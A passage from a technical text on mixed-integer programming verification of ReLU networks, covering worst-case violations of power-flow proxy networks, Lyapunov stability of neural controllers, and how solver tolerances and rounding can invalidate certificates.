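On the 300-node grid, testing alone would have been enough to reject the networks, because the largest line violation in a test sample averaged 96 MW. The worst-case search was more informative on the 118-node grid, where that average was only 1.35 MW but the solver found a violation of 510.8 MW.

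The slack generator had the largest generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks. In 24 of the 35, the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to the slack generator's node. Distributing the mismatch between supply and demand differently might therefore reduce the violations without retraining.

The calculations ran on a laptop. Tightening the bounds took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving both MILPs took another 1.4 minutes.

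### Comparing the network with the true optimum

A network can satisfy every limit and still produce an expensive solution. Venzke and colleagues therefore also looked for the largest distance between the predicted and optimal generator settings, and for the largest extra cost.

Both questions lead to a *two-level problem*. The outer level chooses the demand on which the network does worst, and the inner level finds the cheapest settings for that demand. Adding the grid's limits to the outer problem isn't enough, because the solver could then compare the network with any permitted settings, however expensive. In the triangle, it could pick a demand of 90 MW and let B supply all of it. The network correctly predicts zero for B, but the solver would report an error of 90 MW.

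The remedy is to replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. In these conditions, each limit has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the cost falls as the limit is relaxed. A solution of a linear program is optimal exactly when it meets every constraint and there are non-negative multipliers that, weighted by the constraint coefficients, balance the cost coefficients in the objective and are zero for every limit the solution has not reached.

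In the triangle, replacing a with d − b makes the total cost 10d + 20b. Only two limits ever affect the optimum, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ 2d − 180. If their prices are μ and ν, the conditions are

μ + ν = 20, with μ ≥ 0 and ν ≥ 0,

μ·b = 0,

ν·(b − 2d + 180) = 0.

The prices add up to 20, so at least one is positive and b must equal the corresponding limit. Since b must also satisfy the other limit, it equals the larger of 0 and 2d − 180, which is the optimum found earlier.

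The last two conditions multiply variables together, so they aren't linear. Venzke and colleagues used a method that Fortuny-Amat and McCarl published in 1981, which adds one yes/no variable for each such condition. For the first product, the constraints are

b ≤ M·r and μ ≤ M(1 − r).

If r = 0, b must be zero, and if r = 1, μ must be zero. Another variable, s, does the same for the second product, and the whole two-level problem becomes a single MILP. For the network that predicts 1.5·ReLU(d − 90), the MILP's solution is an error of 5 MW at a demand of 100 MW.

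The network's extra cost means little unless its violations are also considered. At 100 MW, the network's settings cost 1,300 per hour, less than the optimum's 1,400, because they overload a line. The network's largest extra cost over the whole domain is zero, even though its settings are unusable above 90 MW.

| Nodes | Yes/no variables for the optimality conditions | Distance, data | Distance, solver | Extra cost, data | Extra cost, solver |
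|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 86 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 39 | 112 | 6.2% | 64.4% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 57 | 168 | 0.5% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 118 | 410 | 35.0% | 265.7% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The second column counts two limits for every generator and every line. Distances are percentages of the range between a generator's minimum and maximum output. They can exceed 100% because nothing confines the predictions to that range. Extra costs are percentages of the generation cost at full load, and all five exceed the 1% that IEEE Power & Energy Magazine gives as an example of an acceptable excess.

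The two programs together took 0.3 minutes on average for the four smaller grids and 25.6 minutes for the 118-node grid. For the 162- and 300-node grids, the solver didn't reach a proven optimum within three hours. Their optimality conditions need 592 and 936 yes/no variables, while the network needs at most 150, so a smaller network would make these problems only slightly easier.

The constant M can also make the result wrong. Venzke and colleagues set it to 100,000 everywhere and checked after solving that the conditions held and that no constant restricted the solution. This check covers only the solution the solver returned. Suppose M is 30 in the triangle. The constraint b − 2d + 180 ≤ M·s then excludes every demand below 75 MW, because b is zero there and the left-hand side exceeds 30. The solver would still return the error of 5 MW at 100 MW, where no constant restricts the solution.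 If the network also had a larger error at 65 MW, the solver would miss it and the check would still pass. A value as large as 100,000 makes this unlikely, but a proof would need valid upper bounds on the prices and on the distance from each limit.

The method also needs the inner problem to have a unique solution. If two generators cost the same, several settings may be optimal, and the outer level will compare the network's prediction with whichever setting is farthest from it. Venzke and colleagues assume uniqueness and left checking the technical conditions for global optimality to future work.

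An operator who corrects the network's output before using it may care more about the size of the correction. In *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, Tekeler looks for the demand at which the prediction is farthest from the nearest permitted settings. This is another two-level problem, which Tekeler reduces to a single level using duality, the theory behind the prices above.

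### Why the worst cases lie at the edge

The worst cases were on the boundary of the input domain partly for geometric reasons. On each linear piece of the network, a violation is greatest at the edge of the piece, which is either the edge of the domain or a border with another piece. For the maximum to lie inside the domain, the violation must stop rising in every direction at once, which is a harder condition to meet as the number of loads grows. The data probably contribute too, since the network has samples on only one side of the domain's edge and almost none near its corners.

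But the worst case can also be inside the domain. Suppose generator A in the triangle has a capacity of 90 MW, and the network predicts b = 2·ReLU(d − 92), which switches B on slightly too late. A's output peaks at 92 MW when demand is 92 MW, so the worst violation is 2 MW and occurs inside the domain, where a verifier that checked only the boundary would miss it.

Venzke and colleagues checked the same trained networks on a smaller domain. When each load could vary only between 68% and 92% of its maximum, all the worst-case values for the 39-, 57- and 118-node grids fell below 20% of their original size. They concluded that training on a wider domain than the one used in operation would reduce the worst cases.

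The maximum over part of a domain can't exceed the maximum over all of it, so only the size of the decrease supports the idea. But the experiment didn't retrain any network, and an operator can't always widen the training domain. To keep the same proportions while covering loads from 60% to 100%, the training data would have to run from about 47% to 113%. Venzke and colleagues had excluded loads above 100% because optimal power flow often has no solution there, which leaves no correct answer to learn. The alternative is to use the network only on a smaller range of demands and a conventional solver for the rest.

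### Neurons fixed from data

The 2020 calculation depends on the data because it fixes over half of the neurons in the state they kept across all samples. Venzke and colleagues nevertheless call their results "provable" guarantees, and IEEE Power & Energy Magazine describes guarantees of this kind as independent of the quality of the test set.

A neuron can stay off in every sample and still switch on somewhere in the domain. Let x1 to x21 be the positions of 21 loads within their ranges, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and consider the neuron

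ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x21 − 20).

A ReLU neuron might switch on only when almost every load is near its maximum. For independent random loads, the probability of this would be 1 divided by 21 factorial, about 2 in 10^20, so 100,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. If the neuron outputs 1 when every load is at its maximum, and its outgoing weight is 100 MW, fixing it as off omits an effect of 100 MW. A trained network may not contain such a neuron, but the samples can't show whether it does.

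The effect on the result depends on how the program fixes a neuron. One way is to keep the four big-M inequalities and set b to 0 or 1. For a neuron fixed as off, the inequalities then require z ≤ 0, which excludes every input that would switch it on. The solver searches only part of the domain, so its result is a lower bound on the true worst case, as it would be with testing. The other way is to replace the neuron's output with 0 or z and drop the inequalities. The program then covers the whole domain but describes a different network wherever the neuron switches, so its result could be too high or too low. Venzke and colleagues say they fix the neurons' status and eliminate the yes/no variables, which fits either method.

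The finding that sampling badly underestimates the worst case probably holds despite this problem, because one run of the original network can confirm any violation the solver finds. The problem is more serious for the zero line violation on the 57-node grid. Venzke and colleagues describe that result as a certificate that no demand in the domain can overload a line, but there is no violation to confirm, and the claim depends entirely on the fixed neurons keeping their state.

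The sound alternative is to fix a neuron only when proven bounds show that it is stable. Xiao and colleagues describe this test for exact verifiers in the paper that Venzke and colleagues cite for the idea of stable neurons. The test would have required little new machinery, because Venzke and colleagues already computed bounds with full MILPs. The bounds have to come from a program that doesn't assume the states being tested. If a program already contains the constraint z ≤ 0 for a neuron, maximising z can't return a positive number, even if the neuron is unstable.

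Xiao and colleagues also used data to simplify neurons, but they changed the network itself, replacing rarely active neurons with zero and rarely inactive ones with z, and then verified the changed network. As long as the changed network is the one deployed, gaps in the data can affect its accuracy but not the validity of the proof. On an MNIST network, this step reduced the average solving time from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds and the accuracy from 98.99% to 98.94%.

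In a follow-up from the same Danish group, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) give every neuron a binary variable and don't mention fixing neurons from data. Their networks are smaller, with three layers of 20 neurons. They mainly study training with penalties for breaking physical laws, but also report ordinary networks for comparison.

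| Nodes | Generator violation, 2020 | Generator violation, 2021 | Line violation, 2020 | Line violation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 271 MW | 365 MW | 120 MW | 146 MW |
| 118 | 998 MW | 572 MW | 511 MW | 252 MW |
| 162 | 1,563 MW | 1,725 MW | 974 MW | 1,224 MW |

The networks differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fixing neurons, but it suggests that this shortcut doesn't cause the violations of hundreds of megawatts. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also give distances and extra costs for the 162-node grid, which the 2020 calculation couldn't settle within three hours, but they don't state the optimality gap.

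A direct test would solve the same MILPs for the original networks, fixing only the neurons proven to be always active or always inactive. This would determine whether 270.6 MW is the true worst case for the 39-node grid and whether the worst case for the 57-node grid is zero. The networks should be recoverable from the public archive *Supplementary Data and Code for "Learning Optimal Power Flow"* (2020).

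## Output stability and closed-loop stability (from 2020)

Some guarantees compare two outputs, whereas a generator limit concerns only one at a time. For example, an operator may want to know how far a small error in a load measurement could shift the network's prediction. It is harder to check a network that controls a machine, because each output affects the next input, and the machine may never settle even if every command stays within its limits.

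### Two copies of one network

We can bound how far the output moves between two nearby inputs by putting two copies of the network into the program. The first copy maps x to y, and the second maps x′ to y′. Both inputs must lie in the domain, and linear constraints keep them close together. The solver then maximises y′ − y. Swapping the two inputs turns a rise into an equal fall, so the maximum bounds changes in both directions.

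In the two-neuron example, if each input moves by at most 0.1, the constraints are

−0.1 ≤ x1′ − x1 ≤ 0.1 and −0.1 ≤ x2′ − x2 ≤ 0.1.

The maximum change in output is 0.2. For instance, moving from (0.5, 0) to (0.6, 0) raises the output from 1 to 1.2. The output range alone, 0 to 2, proves only that the output changes by at most 2, because that bound doesn't depend on the input shift being only 0.1.

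The second copy doubles the number of yes/no variables, as it did for Cheng and colleagues in 2017. The relaxation is also very loose. In the example, it gives a bound of 2.1, worse than the 2 from the output range. With x = (0, 0) and x′ = (0.1, 0), it allows the first copy to output 0 while each neuron of the second copy outputs 1.05, because the relaxed constraints don't force the two copies' neurons to have similar outputs when the inputs are close.

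*Twin-network encodings* add this missing link. For each neuron, they include two difference variables, d = z′ − z and e = h′ − h. When a ReLU's input z changes, its output h either stays the same or moves in the same direction, and never by more than z does. So e always lies between 0 and d.

In the example, d1 is the sum of the two input changes and d2 is the first change minus the second. Both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Relaxing the condition e ≤ max(0, d) gives e ≤ (d + 0.2)/2, by the same calculation as for a single ReLU. Adding this inequality for the two neurons gives

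y′ − y ≤ (x1′ − x1) + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

| Method | Proven limit on the change |
|---|---|
| exact output range | 2 |
| two copies, first relaxation | 2.1 |
| two copies with difference variables, first relaxation | 0.3 |
| two copies, solved to the end | 0.2 |

The difference variables can't replace the two copies. Suppose x1 lies between −1 and −0.5 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4. Both neurons are then always off, so the output never changes. The constraints on d and e alone would still allow a change of 0.2, because they don't depend on where the inputs are. A complete method keeps both copies and adds the differences to tighten the relaxation.

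### Lipschitz constants

Solving a two-copy program answers the question for one size of input change, whereas a Lipschitz constant L covers every size. A *local* Lipschitz constant holds on a given input domain.

We can find L for a ReLU network from the slopes of its linear pieces. If no input moves by more than δ and the network stays on one piece, the output moves by at most δ times the sum of the absolute slopes. The straight line between two input points may cross several pieces, but the output can't change faster than on the steepest one. The two-neuron example has slopes of (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0) on its four triangles. The largest sum of absolute slopes is 2, so L is 2.

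A MILP can search the pieces without listing them, because the yes/no variables determine the slopes. In the example, the slope is b1 + b2 for x1 and b1 − b2 for x2. The program maximises |b1 + b2| + |b1 − b2|, and the big-M constraints ensure that some input in the domain produces the chosen pattern. For a deeper network, the program also computes slopes backwards from the output, keeping the slope at each neuron if b = 1 and replacing it with zero if b = 0. This takes a few more big-M inequalities. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) note in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that MILP techniques can compute this constant, and cite *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* by Jordan and Dimakis (2020).

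The result can be too high if several neurons switch at the same input. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The program computes this slope as b1 + b2. At x = 0, both neurons have z = 0, so the solver may set both b1 and b2 to 1 and return a slope of 2, which is still a valid upper bound. The neuron pairs that ReluSplitter creates have this form.

For large input changes, the two-copy program gives tighter bounds than the Lipschitz constant. If the inputs of the two-neuron example can move by 1.5, the Lipschitz constant bounds the output change by 3, although the output only ranges from 0 to 2. The two-copy program gives exactly 2.

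### Monotonicity

Some networks should never lower their output when a particular input rises. To check this, we again use two copies of the network. That input must be at least as large in the second copy as in the first, and the other inputs must be equal. The solver then maximises the fall in output, y − y′, where y is the first copy's output and y′ is the second's. If the maximum is zero, the network is monotone in that input.

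The two-neuron example is monotone in x1 but not in x2. Increasing x2 from −1 to 0 with x1 = 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and no other increase in x2 lowers it by more.

Several benchmarks in the annual verification competition contain such claims. According to Ladner and colleagues, one includes networks that estimate the size of database query results, where a larger input should give a larger estimate. Another includes networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. Its monotonicity queries start from a given sensor reading and cover shifts of 5% to 20%.

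The competition's original file format couldn't express a claim about two applications of one network, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks, available only in the new format, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

### What it takes to prove that a system settles

In control engineering, the *plant* is the machine that a controller steers, and its *state* is the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment. A pendulum's state, for example, is its angle and speed of rotation.

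Suppose a plant has a single number x as its state, with a target of 0. The controller's command u must lie between −1 and 1, and one time step later the state is 2x + u. Without control, the state doubles at every step. The controller computes −1.5x and cuts off the result at −1 and 1. Two ReLUs are enough for the cut-off, because

1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(v + 1))

equals v when v is between −1 and 1, and the nearer limit otherwise.

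If x is between −2/3 and 2/3, the command is −1.5x and the state halves. If x is above 2/3, the command is −1 and the next state is 2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 1. From 0.9, the state moves to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and then keeps halving. From 1.2, it moves to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, and keeps growing. The commands stay within their limits in both cases.

A Lyapunov function V is like height in a bowl. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases with every step. In the one-state example, V = |x| meets these conditions for every x between −1 and 1. This interval is the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the system settles at the target.

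The conditions at the target are essential. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, consider a plant whose state simply doubles at every step, and the function

V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5.

For every x between −0.5 and 0.5 except the target, V is positive and falls at each step. But V is 3.2 at the target and lower on either side, so it falls as the state moves away from the target.

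A proof of stability also needs an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Suppose a solver has shown that V falls at every step from anywhere in a box of pendulum angles and speeds. A pendulum moving fast near the edge of the box may leave it at the next step, and the solver has proven nothing about V outside. The standard remedy is to choose a number c for which every state with V ≤ c lies inside the box. V can't rise from such a state, so the system stays in this smaller set and V keeps falling.

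### Following the state forward

One way to prove that a system settles is to compute which states it can reach after each step, as Karg and Lucia do in their 2020 paper *Stability and Feasibility of Neural Network-Based Controllers via Output Range Analysis*. Schwan and colleagues describe the method as a reachability analysis that uses a MILP representation of the controller to check stability and whether states and commands stay within their limits.

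In the one-state example, suppose the state starts between −0.8 and 0.8. Maximising and minimising 2x + u gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6 after one step and −0.3 to 0.3 after two. The one-step range lies inside the starting set, so the starting set is invariant. After the first step, the controller never reaches its limits, so the state halves at each step and converges to zero.

Interval arithmetic would fail here because it bounds 2x (at most 1.6) and u (at most 1) separately, which allows a next state of 2.6. The MILP avoids this error because the plant and the controller use the same x, and a large positive x always comes with a negative command.

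With several state variables, the set of possible next states can have a complicated shape, and each MILP gives only its extent in one direction. The analysis can continue from a polytope that encloses the set, but the polytope also includes states the system cannot reach, and this excess grows from step to step. Alternatively, a single MILP can cover all the steps by including a copy of the controller for each one, but every copy adds binary variables.

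### Searching for a controller and a Lyapunov function together

Proving stability with a Lyapunov function requires checking only one step ahead, but the function has to be found first. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, trained one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function, and used a third to model the plant. All three had leaky ReLUs, so the whole system was piecewise linear and a solver could check the Lyapunov conditions exactly.

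A ReLU network on its own is a poor Lyapunov function. The target usually lies inside one of the network's linear pieces, and a linear function that is zero there is either flat or negative on one side. Dai and colleagues therefore added a sum of absolute values, which is zero at the target and rises in every direction. They trained this term along with the networks.

Two MILPs check a candidate V over a box around the target. The first finds the state where V falls furthest short of a small multiple of the absolute-value term. Requiring V to be at least this multiple replaces the condition "V is positive", because a MILP can't express strict inequalities. The second finds the state where V's decrease in one step falls furthest short of a fixed percentage of its current value. If both maximum shortfalls are zero, the conditions hold throughout the box.

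Otherwise the solver returns the worst counterexample. In the one-state example with V = |x| and a domain from −1.2 to 1.2, if the condition only requires V to fall, one worst counterexample is x = 1.2, where V rises by 0.2. Dai and colleagues tried two ways of using counterexamples to improve the networks.

- The first method adds them to the training data, retrains and checks again. The solver usually meets other counterexamples during its search, and the method adds these as well.
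- The second method changes the weights directly to reduce the worst violation. It fixes the yes/no variables at their optimal values, which leaves a linear problem whose optimum has a computable slope with respect to each weight.

Once a candidate passes, a third MILP finds the smallest value of V on the boundary of the box. Every state inside the box with a lower value of V belongs to the region of attraction.

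The table shows the mean time for the whole search, including training and repeated checks, and the boxes are fairly small. A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers, and the planar model restricts it to a vertical plane.

| Plant | State variables | Hidden neurons (plant model, controller, V) | Adding counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inverted pendulum | 2 | 10, 4, 16 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
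| planar quadrotor | 6 | 14, 10, 24 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| full quadrotor | 12 | 20, 24, 36 | unfinished after 5 days | 65.7 h |

The 948-second figure excludes two of ten runs, which reached a six-hour limit, and the figures for the full quadrotor come from only three runs. Larger boxes took longer. The pendulum took up to three hours for a box that covered a full turn, and the planar quadrotor took a day.

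These networks are tiny compared with the image classifiers in the earlier tests. The check is harder than their size suggests because the second MILP contains the Lyapunov network twice, once for the current state and once for the next. For the full quadrotor, that program has 116 hidden neurons in total, and its 12-dimensional input domain covers a whole operating region. Dai and colleagues call scalability their biggest challenge and identify the MILPs as the bottleneck.

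They also simulated the planar quadrotor from 10,000 random starting states. The neural controller reached the target from 9,996 of them and a standard linear controller from 8,078. The linear controller ignored the thrust limits, which probably explains much of the difference. Some starting states lay outside the verified box, so the simulations support the controller but don't extend the proof.

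### Comparing a network with the controller it imitates

Often an engineer already has a stable controller that is too slow. *Predictive control* solves an optimisation problem for the best sequence of commands over the next several steps, applies the first command, then solves the problem again from the new state. A small device may have to do this thousands of times per second. Storing the solutions in advance takes a lot of memory. Schwan and colleagues cite a plant with only two state variables for which the stored solution needed 518 kB of memory and 12.9 ms per command, while a network that imitated it needed 17 kB and 1.5 ms.

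The original controller's proof of stability does not apply to the network that imitates it. To prove the network stable, Schwan and colleagues calculated the largest difference between the two controllers' commands. For a linear plant with linear limits and a quadratic cost, the KKT conditions describe the predictive controller exactly, as they did optimal power flow. The program therefore includes both the network and the KKT conditions, gives them the same state x, and maximises the difference between the commands. It is similar to a two-copy program, but an optimisation problem replaces the second network.

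The one-state example shows how a limit on this difference leads to stability. Suppose a network imitates the original controller with an error of at most 0.1. While the original command is within its limits, the next state is 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.1, so the state shrinks until it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. It then stays in this interval, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The error may keep it from reaching zero, so the controller switches to the exact rule u = −1.5x inside the interval. The error also shrinks the region of attraction, because near the upper edge the next state can be 2x − 0.9, which is below x only if x is less than 0.9.

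Schwan and colleagues applied this argument to a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage to another. Its state consists of a current and a voltage, and the command is the fraction of time a switch is closed. They designed a predictive controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in the command, then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each on 5,000 of the controller's decisions. The solver found that the network's command differs from the controller's by at most 0.073. Since this is below 0.1, the network keeps the converter within its limits and brings it into a small invariant set around the target, from every state that the predictive controller can handle.

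A difference that exceeds the tolerance doesn't prove instability. Schwan and colleagues also studied an ordinary predictive controller with no built-in tolerance, and an imitation whose command was off by up to 0.24. The largest error occurred at a voltage of 6.79, close to the limit of 7. They still proved the imitation stable by checking a Lyapunov function V directly. They set V to the total cost predicted by the predictive controller from each state, and used the solver to confirm that the imitation always lowers it.

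This second check has two drawbacks. It subtracts one quadratic function from another, so the relaxed problem isn't convex and the solver has to branch on continuous variables too. It also proves stability only on some region around the target. Schwan and colleagues could compute an outer bound on that region, but the part inside it that they could guarantee was very small. With the error-tolerant controller, the region is known from the start.

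They compared the direct check with a method by Fabiani and Goulart that uses Lipschitz constants. The test plant was a *double integrator*, whose state consists of a position and a speed. The Lipschitz method has two stages.

- If the worst-case difference is below 0.167, the state settles near the target. The larger test networks met this condition.
- If the difference is also below 0.001, and the difference changes slowly enough from state to state (a Lipschitz constant below 0.044), the state converges to the target itself. No network met either of these conditions.

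The limit on the slope is hard to meet because a small difference can still be steep. If the difference changes from −0.001 to 0.001 over a distance of 0.001, its slope is 2. The direct check avoids this problem because it tests only whether V falls. It proved stability even for very small networks, but failed for some with one layer of 8 to 12 neurons. Schwan and colleagues attribute these failures to chance in the training.

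Solving times grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons in each layer. Longer planning horizons also increased solving times, because every limit at every future step adds a yes/no variable. On larger problems, the Lyapunov checks finished sooner than calculating the worst-case difference, although the checks are a type of problem that is harder in theory. Schwan and colleagues say that their method need not perform worse as the number of state variables grows, but each of their plants had only two.

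### Rival certificates

*Sum-of-squares* methods use no yes/no variables. They describe a ReLU by three polynomial conditions,

h ≥ 0, h − z ≥ 0 and h(h − z) = 0.

The third condition requires h to be 0 or z, and the first two require it to be the larger of the two, so the description is exact. The method then searches for a polynomial V and proves its required properties by writing certain expressions as sums of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 can't be negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. Finding such sums is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex problem.

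This approach finds V itself, while the MILP checks test a candidate. The plant's equations can be polynomials instead of piecewise-linear functions. The approach can also prove stability from every possible state, while a big-M formulation needs a bounded domain. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which have internal memory, and improved the estimate of the region of attraction.

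But some nonnegative polynomials can't be written as sums of squares, so the search can fail even if the system is stable. A failed search also yields no counterexample, whereas a MILP returns the state at which the candidate fails. Proofs for a limited region also need extra care. The plant with the doubling state passes the local test for a falling V, and Detailleur and colleagues describe how existing methods need a second program to rule out such cases. No method avoids the difficulty in general, because deciding whether a controlled system is stable is NP-hard even when the controller has a single neuron.

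A different approach limits the imitation error without any search over the network. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, combine Lipschitz constants with the spacing of the training data. The basic argument is short. Suppose every state lies within a distance r of some training sample, and the network's error at the samples is at most η. If the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network are L1 and L2, the error anywhere is at most

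η + (L1 + L2)·r.

If both constants are 1.5 and r is 0.01, the error between samples exceeds the error at the samples by at most 0.03. The total error then counts as a disturbance that the predictive controller must tolerate, as in the converter example.

Alsmeier and colleagues can therefore handle nonlinear plants, and the amount of work grows exponentially with the number of state variables rather than the number of neurons. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and every state must be within 0.01 of a sample in each variable, a grid needs 50 samples for one variable, 6.25 million for four and about 2 × 10^20 for twelve. They demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables.

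The method also has to leave room for errors that build up over the planning period. If the plant can stretch a deviation by a factor L at each step, the allowance after n steps is

(L^n − 1)/(L − 1)

times the allowance for one step. For L = 1.2, this is about 26 times after ten steps and 187 times after twenty, which may leave no permitted states at all. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a long planning period can make the problem infeasible in extreme cases. A MILP measures the actual worst-case difference, so it can accept networks that this bound would reject, provided the solver finishes.

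### The size of current benchmarks

Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition test certificates for controlled systems.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Networks | Parameters | Queries | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 1 | 275 | 80 | about 27 s |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 12 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | about 90 s |

LSNC-ReLU tests a Lyapunov function V for a planar quadrotor, the same kind of plant as Dai and colleagues' medium-sized one. A small ReLU network replaces the plant's equations. Each query covers a random ring of states in which V lies between two values. Proving that V decreases in one ring doesn't prove it for the states outside, so a full proof would need rings that cover the whole region and a separate argument for the states closest to the target. The networks in cersyve contain similar certificates for several control systems.

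Neither benchmark has more than six inputs, half as many as the full quadrotor of 2021. The time limits aren't comparable with the much longer times that Dai and colleagues needed for their quadrotors, because a benchmark query checks a finished certificate, whereas the 2021 times include training and many rounds of checking. The organisers also cap the total time for each benchmark, so these sizes suit a contest between tools and aren't an upper limit on what anyone could verify.

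### When the model of the plant is wrong

All of these proofs apply to a model of the plant. In the one-state example, the model's next state is 2x + u, and V = |x| decreases from every state between −0.9 and 0.9 except the target. If the real plant follows 2.2x + u instead, the state moves from 0.9 to 0.98, then to about 1.16, and keeps growing. A 10% error in one coefficient is enough to break the guarantee for a state inside the certified region, even though the solver made no mistake.

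Dai and colleagues saw a milder form of this with the full quadrotor. Their plant model had a mean squared error of about 10^−4, compared with about 10^−6 for the smaller plants, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. When they simulated the controller with the original equations of motion, V sometimes rose, although the certificate rules this out for the learned model. The quadrotor still reached its target in every simulation, but these tests don't prove that it always will.

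Drgoňa and colleagues recommend building known physics into learned models, because models based on data alone may give unrealistic or unstable predictions. This can make the model more accurate, but a proof about the real plant also needs a limit on the model's largest error in the domain. A mean squared error on samples doesn't limit that error, just as a small average error on test data doesn't limit a network's worst violation.

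With such a limit, the proof can treat the model's error as a disturbance. If the engineer in the one-state example knows only that the coefficient lies between 2 and 2.2, V is certain to fall only when x is between about −0.83 and 0.83. The certified region is smaller, but the proof holds for every plant whose coefficient is in that range.

The converter's controller tolerates a disturbance of 0.1 in the command. Schwan and colleagues note that such an allowance normally covers the distortion caused by switching, but in their proof the network's imitation error can take up as much as 0.073 of it. That leaves 0.027 for the switching and for any model error that acts like a change in the command. The controller they ran on a real converter was the imitation of the ordinary predictive controller, whose proof includes no allowance for disturbances. It stayed within the limits and settled in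 2.33 ms.

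## Rounding errors and proofs that can be checked (from 2020)

A proof about a network applies only to a model of the network, just as a stability proof applies only to a model of the plant. The MILP describes the network in exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds the result of almost every operation, and so does the solver that checks it. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can invalidate a certificate if the network comes very close to a limit, or if someone has designed the network to make them grow.

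### What the solver accepts as a solution

A solver that works with rounded numbers can't require every constraint to hold exactly, or it would reject correct solutions because of an error in the sixteenth digit. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001 and treats a variable as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of one, according to its *Tolerances and User-Scaling*.

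The second tolerance affects the big-M formulation. Suppose a neuron has l = −100,000 and u = 100,000, and the solver treats it as inactive. With b = 0, the inequality h ≤ u·b would force h to be 0. But the solver also accepts b = 0.00001, which lets h be as large as 100,000 × 0.00001 = 1. The other upper limit, h ≤ z − l(1 − b), allows anything up to z + 99,999. An "inactive" neuron can therefore output 1 even when z is −5.

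The same happens to active neurons. If both neurons of the two-neuron example have constants of ±100,000, the solver can set b1 = b2 = 0.99999, which lets each output exceed its true value by up to 1. At the input (1, 0), it may then accept h1 = h2 = 2 and report a maximum of 4 instead of 2. With the correct constants of ±2, the same tolerance raises the maximum only to 2.00004.

A user can tighten the tolerance, but Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* can't be set below 10^−9, and Gurobi warns that very small values may make the solver much slower. Even at the minimum, the inactive neuron could output 0.0001. Indicator constraints may be more accurate but are often slower. Gurobi recommends smaller constants where possible, which is another reason to compute tight neuron bounds.

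Tolerances of this kind enlarge the set of accepted solutions, so by themselves they cause false alarms rather than false proofs. Running the network at (1, 0) gives 2 and reveals the error. But the verifier must not conclude from this that the claim holds, because a solver that has wrongly accepted a value of 4 discards every case whose upper bound is below 4, including any that contain a real counterexample.

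Errors in the other direction can produce false proofs. A verifier often proves a claim by showing that the constraints describing a counterexample have no solution, so if an error makes the solver miss a solution, the verifier certifies a false claim. Gurobi demonstrates this kind of error with a linear program whose variables it multiplies by random factors, which mathematically changes only the units. With factors of up to 10^7, the solver still found the correct optimum but issued several warnings. With factors of up to 10^8, it stopped almost immediately and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded", which a verifier with a bounded input domain would take as proof that no counterexample exists.

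Gurobi doesn't consider this a bug, because it follows from using fixed tolerances with very large and very small numbers. The company also acknowledges in *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* that it can't prove mathematically that the solution of a mixed-integer problem is optimal.

### Rounding in the network itself

Even with a perfect solver, the network's own computation would still have rounding errors. Computers store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in double precision and 7 in single precision. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because adding 1 to 10^17 changes nothing. If it computes 10^17 − 10^17 first, the result is 1.

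The order of the additions depends on the software library, not on the weights and constants that define the network. On a graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel, the order may also change from one run to the next.

Rounding has little effect on ordinary networks. In single precision, the error in a weighted sum of n terms is at most about n × 6 × 10^−8 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order they are added in. For 50 terms whose absolute values add up to 1,000 MW, the error is at most about 0.003 MW. Later layers can amplify such errors, but rounding is very unlikely to account for the violations of hundreds of megawatts in the power-grid networks. Rounding matters when a network satisfies a limit by a tiny margin.

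### Certificates that failed on ordinary networks

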